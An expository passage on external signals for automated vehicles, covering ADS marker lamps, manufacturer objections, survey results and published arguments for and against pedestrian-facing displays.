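Supporters of marker lamps argue that other road users could adapt to an automated vehicle if they recognised it. *Marker Lights for Automated Driving*, a position paper from the German motoring club ADAC, makes this argument and calls for lamps visible from all sides. The September proposal to the UN group also lists easier enforcement, smoother passage for emergency vehicles and greater public acceptance as benefits. France called the lamp a "soft way" to introduce a signal of automated status, according to GlobalAutoRegs, while the United Kingdom reserved its position.

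Vehicle manufacturers oppose making the lamps compulsory. GlobalAutoRegs' *Position paper on ADS marker lamps* summarises their objections. They argue that no net safety benefit has been demonstrated in real traffic, and they fear that the lamps would help people to attack automated vehicles, rob unattended lorries or target children travelling alone. These fears are plausible, but the paper gives no figures for them. Manufacturers also have an interest in avoiding the cost of a compulsory lamp.

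The crossing game suggests that marker lamps could lead pedestrians to take advantage of automated cars. In the earlier example, a pedestrian who could not tell automated vehicles from others had reason to wait until about 91% of traffic was automated. With reliable lamps, the pedestrian could let unlit cars pass and step out in front of the first lit one. The risk mainly concerns private cars like the Mercedes, since robotaxis are already easy to recognise.

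Fake lamps would be more dangerous. Some owners might fit turquoise lamps to cars they drive themselves. With the same invented failure rates, 1 in 100 for drivers and 1 in 10,000 for software, stepping out in front of a lit car becomes a bad choice if more than about 9% of lit cars are fakes. Pedestrians could not easily tell when the share had passed that level.

Even a genuine marker lamp does not show how well the software drives. Waymo has a long safety record, and other companies may have almost none, but their lamps would look the same. In Lee and See's terms, the lamp could worsen the resolution of trust, because people would extend the trust one company had earned to every vehicle with a turquoise lamp. Company markings help more, at least for people who can read them and know the company's record.

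China submitted the largest survey on the question to the UN task force in November 2026. Of 4,865 people in 26 Chinese provinces, 83.6% supported marker lamps, but only 26.1% would accept a higher vehicle price. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 72.3% of pedestrians hesitated when they saw an automated vehicle, 78.1% of cyclists said they would slow down, and 64.0% of drivers said they would change lanes to keep away.

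These answers suggest that far more people would hang back from a marked vehicle than exploit it. They also give reason to doubt that marking makes traffic safer or smoother. A pedestrian who hesitates in front of a stopping car delays both of them, and each driver who changes lanes creates a small risk for others. But these are self-reports, and people who enjoy testing the cars may not have admitted it. Researchers could learn more by fitting lamps to some cars in an existing fleet and comparing how pedestrians respond to cars with and without them.

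### Eight arguments about external interfaces

De Winter and Dodou ask whether automated vehicles need external interfaces. They give three arguments against the interfaces and five in favour, and the best reply to an argument is often one from the opposing side.

De Winter and Dodou's first argument against displays is that pedestrians can already learn what they need to know from a vehicle's movement, so nothing has to replace the driver. Supporters can reply that a display is useful even if it replaces nothing. Software usually plans to stop before the car begins to brake, and a display can show pedestrians that plan, whereas a human driver has few ways to announce it. De Winter and Dodou call this possible gain "superhuman performance" and give it as their first argument in favour of displays.

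De Clercq and colleagues' experiment suggests that a display can save pedestrians time, since people felt safe sooner when it changed before the car slowed. A pedestrian who crosses that early, though, has only the display to rely on. The Leeds experiment with false signals suggests that pedestrians should wait to see the car slow, but waiting loses much of the time saved.

De Winter and Dodou also argue that a gap does exist because eye contact matters. In one of their studies, 36 people walked through a parking garage wearing eye trackers and often glanced at drivers. They also looked at wheels and the backs of cars, apparently gathering whatever information they could. De Winter and Dodou concede that a missing driver is "not disastrous". The case for replacing eye contact is strongest for a car that is close and slow.

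The second argument against displays is that designers cannot agree on words, colours or whether to instruct people. Colour is also a problem because some shades of cyan look green. De Winter and Dodou consider the possibility that nobody will ever resolve these problems and that it is best to have no display. Tran and colleagues reply that indicators and brake lights were once optional additions to hand signals and only gradually became standard. This is a good reply, but an indicator always simply showed the direction of a turn, while designers have yet to agree on what the new displays should communicate.

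The third argument against displays is that they may cause harm by distracting people, confusing them or leading them to rely on a signal that is wrong or meant for someone else. De Winter and Dodou reply, in another of their arguments for displays, that people also misread movement, as most of the pedestrians and cyclists in the European crash analysis did.

New kinds of movement would not necessarily be clearer. Sripada and colleagues showed 1,104 people animations of a car that shifted sideways in its lane to signal that it would stop. Few understood the manoeuvre, and many thought the car was avoiding them or had a fault. But a car that detects people reliably and brakes early can prevent a collision even when they misunderstand its movements. Better detection is therefore a more direct remedy than a display for the crashes in that analysis.

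Some evidence from outside the laboratory supports the argument that pedestrians want displays. Monzel and colleagues put front brake lights on 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months, then questioned 197 staff who had encountered them. Staff rated how often they had positive and negative experiences on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and the averages were 3.35 for positive experiences and 1.99 for negative ones. In Forke and colleagues' trial of an automated shuttle, 17 of 30 people considered its display necessary, 8 found it helpful but not necessary, and 5 thought it unnecessary.

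But people can want a signal without using it. Most of the people Cefkin and colleagues interviewed on a busy street liked the idea of a light strip they had not noticed. The airport study is more persuasive because it lasted for months, but it tested a front brake light, which only confirms that a vehicle is braking. The light's popularity is therefore weak evidence about displays that show what a vehicle will do next.

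De Winter and Dodou also argue that a display can convey more than an intention to stop. It can show that the software is driving, confirm what the car has detected or help road users cooperate. Epke and colleagues tested a simulated car that answered a pedestrian's hand gesture with "I SEE YOU", and people stopped gesturing sooner because they knew the car had understood. A reply like this might have helped the family who waved a driverless car on. Ter Borg and colleagues proposed that a parked car could warn a pedestrian about another car approaching out of view.

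Pedestrians may wrongly take a message that a car has seen them as a promise that it will stop. In Tempe, such a message from the Uber car to Elaine Herzberg would have been true, but it could have made her less careful.

### When, for whom and in what form

Tran and colleagues think that asking whether cars need displays is too broad. They propose asking when a display is necessary, for whom and in what form. Displays might help in a car park or a shared street, where nobody has clear priority, but add little at a crossing with traffic lights. Children, older people and disabled people might need them more than others. Regulators could require the same small set of signals on every vehicle and let companies add others for particular places or groups.

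They compare this with the history of audible pedestrian crossings. Organisations of blind people in the United States once disagreed about whether such crossings were needed, and some critics feared that people would rely on them too much. The debate later shifted to which junctions should have them and what sounds they should make.

The comparison supports asking narrower questions, but the signal at an audible crossing applies to everybody waiting there, while a display on a car is visible to people with different paths and priorities. A company cannot show the display only to the children among them. Signals that companies add for particular places could also bring back the confusion that a common standard is supposed to prevent. Turn indicators, by contrast, all mean that the car is going to turn, even though manufacturers may vary their look.

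Tran and colleagues also suggest that cities where automated vehicles are new may need more explicit signals at first, and fewer once people are used to the vehicles. But in the experiments, people who had got used to a front brake light were slower to notice a vehicle braking without it, so a display that a company introduces to reassure pedestrians may be hard to remove once they have learned to rely on it when crossing.
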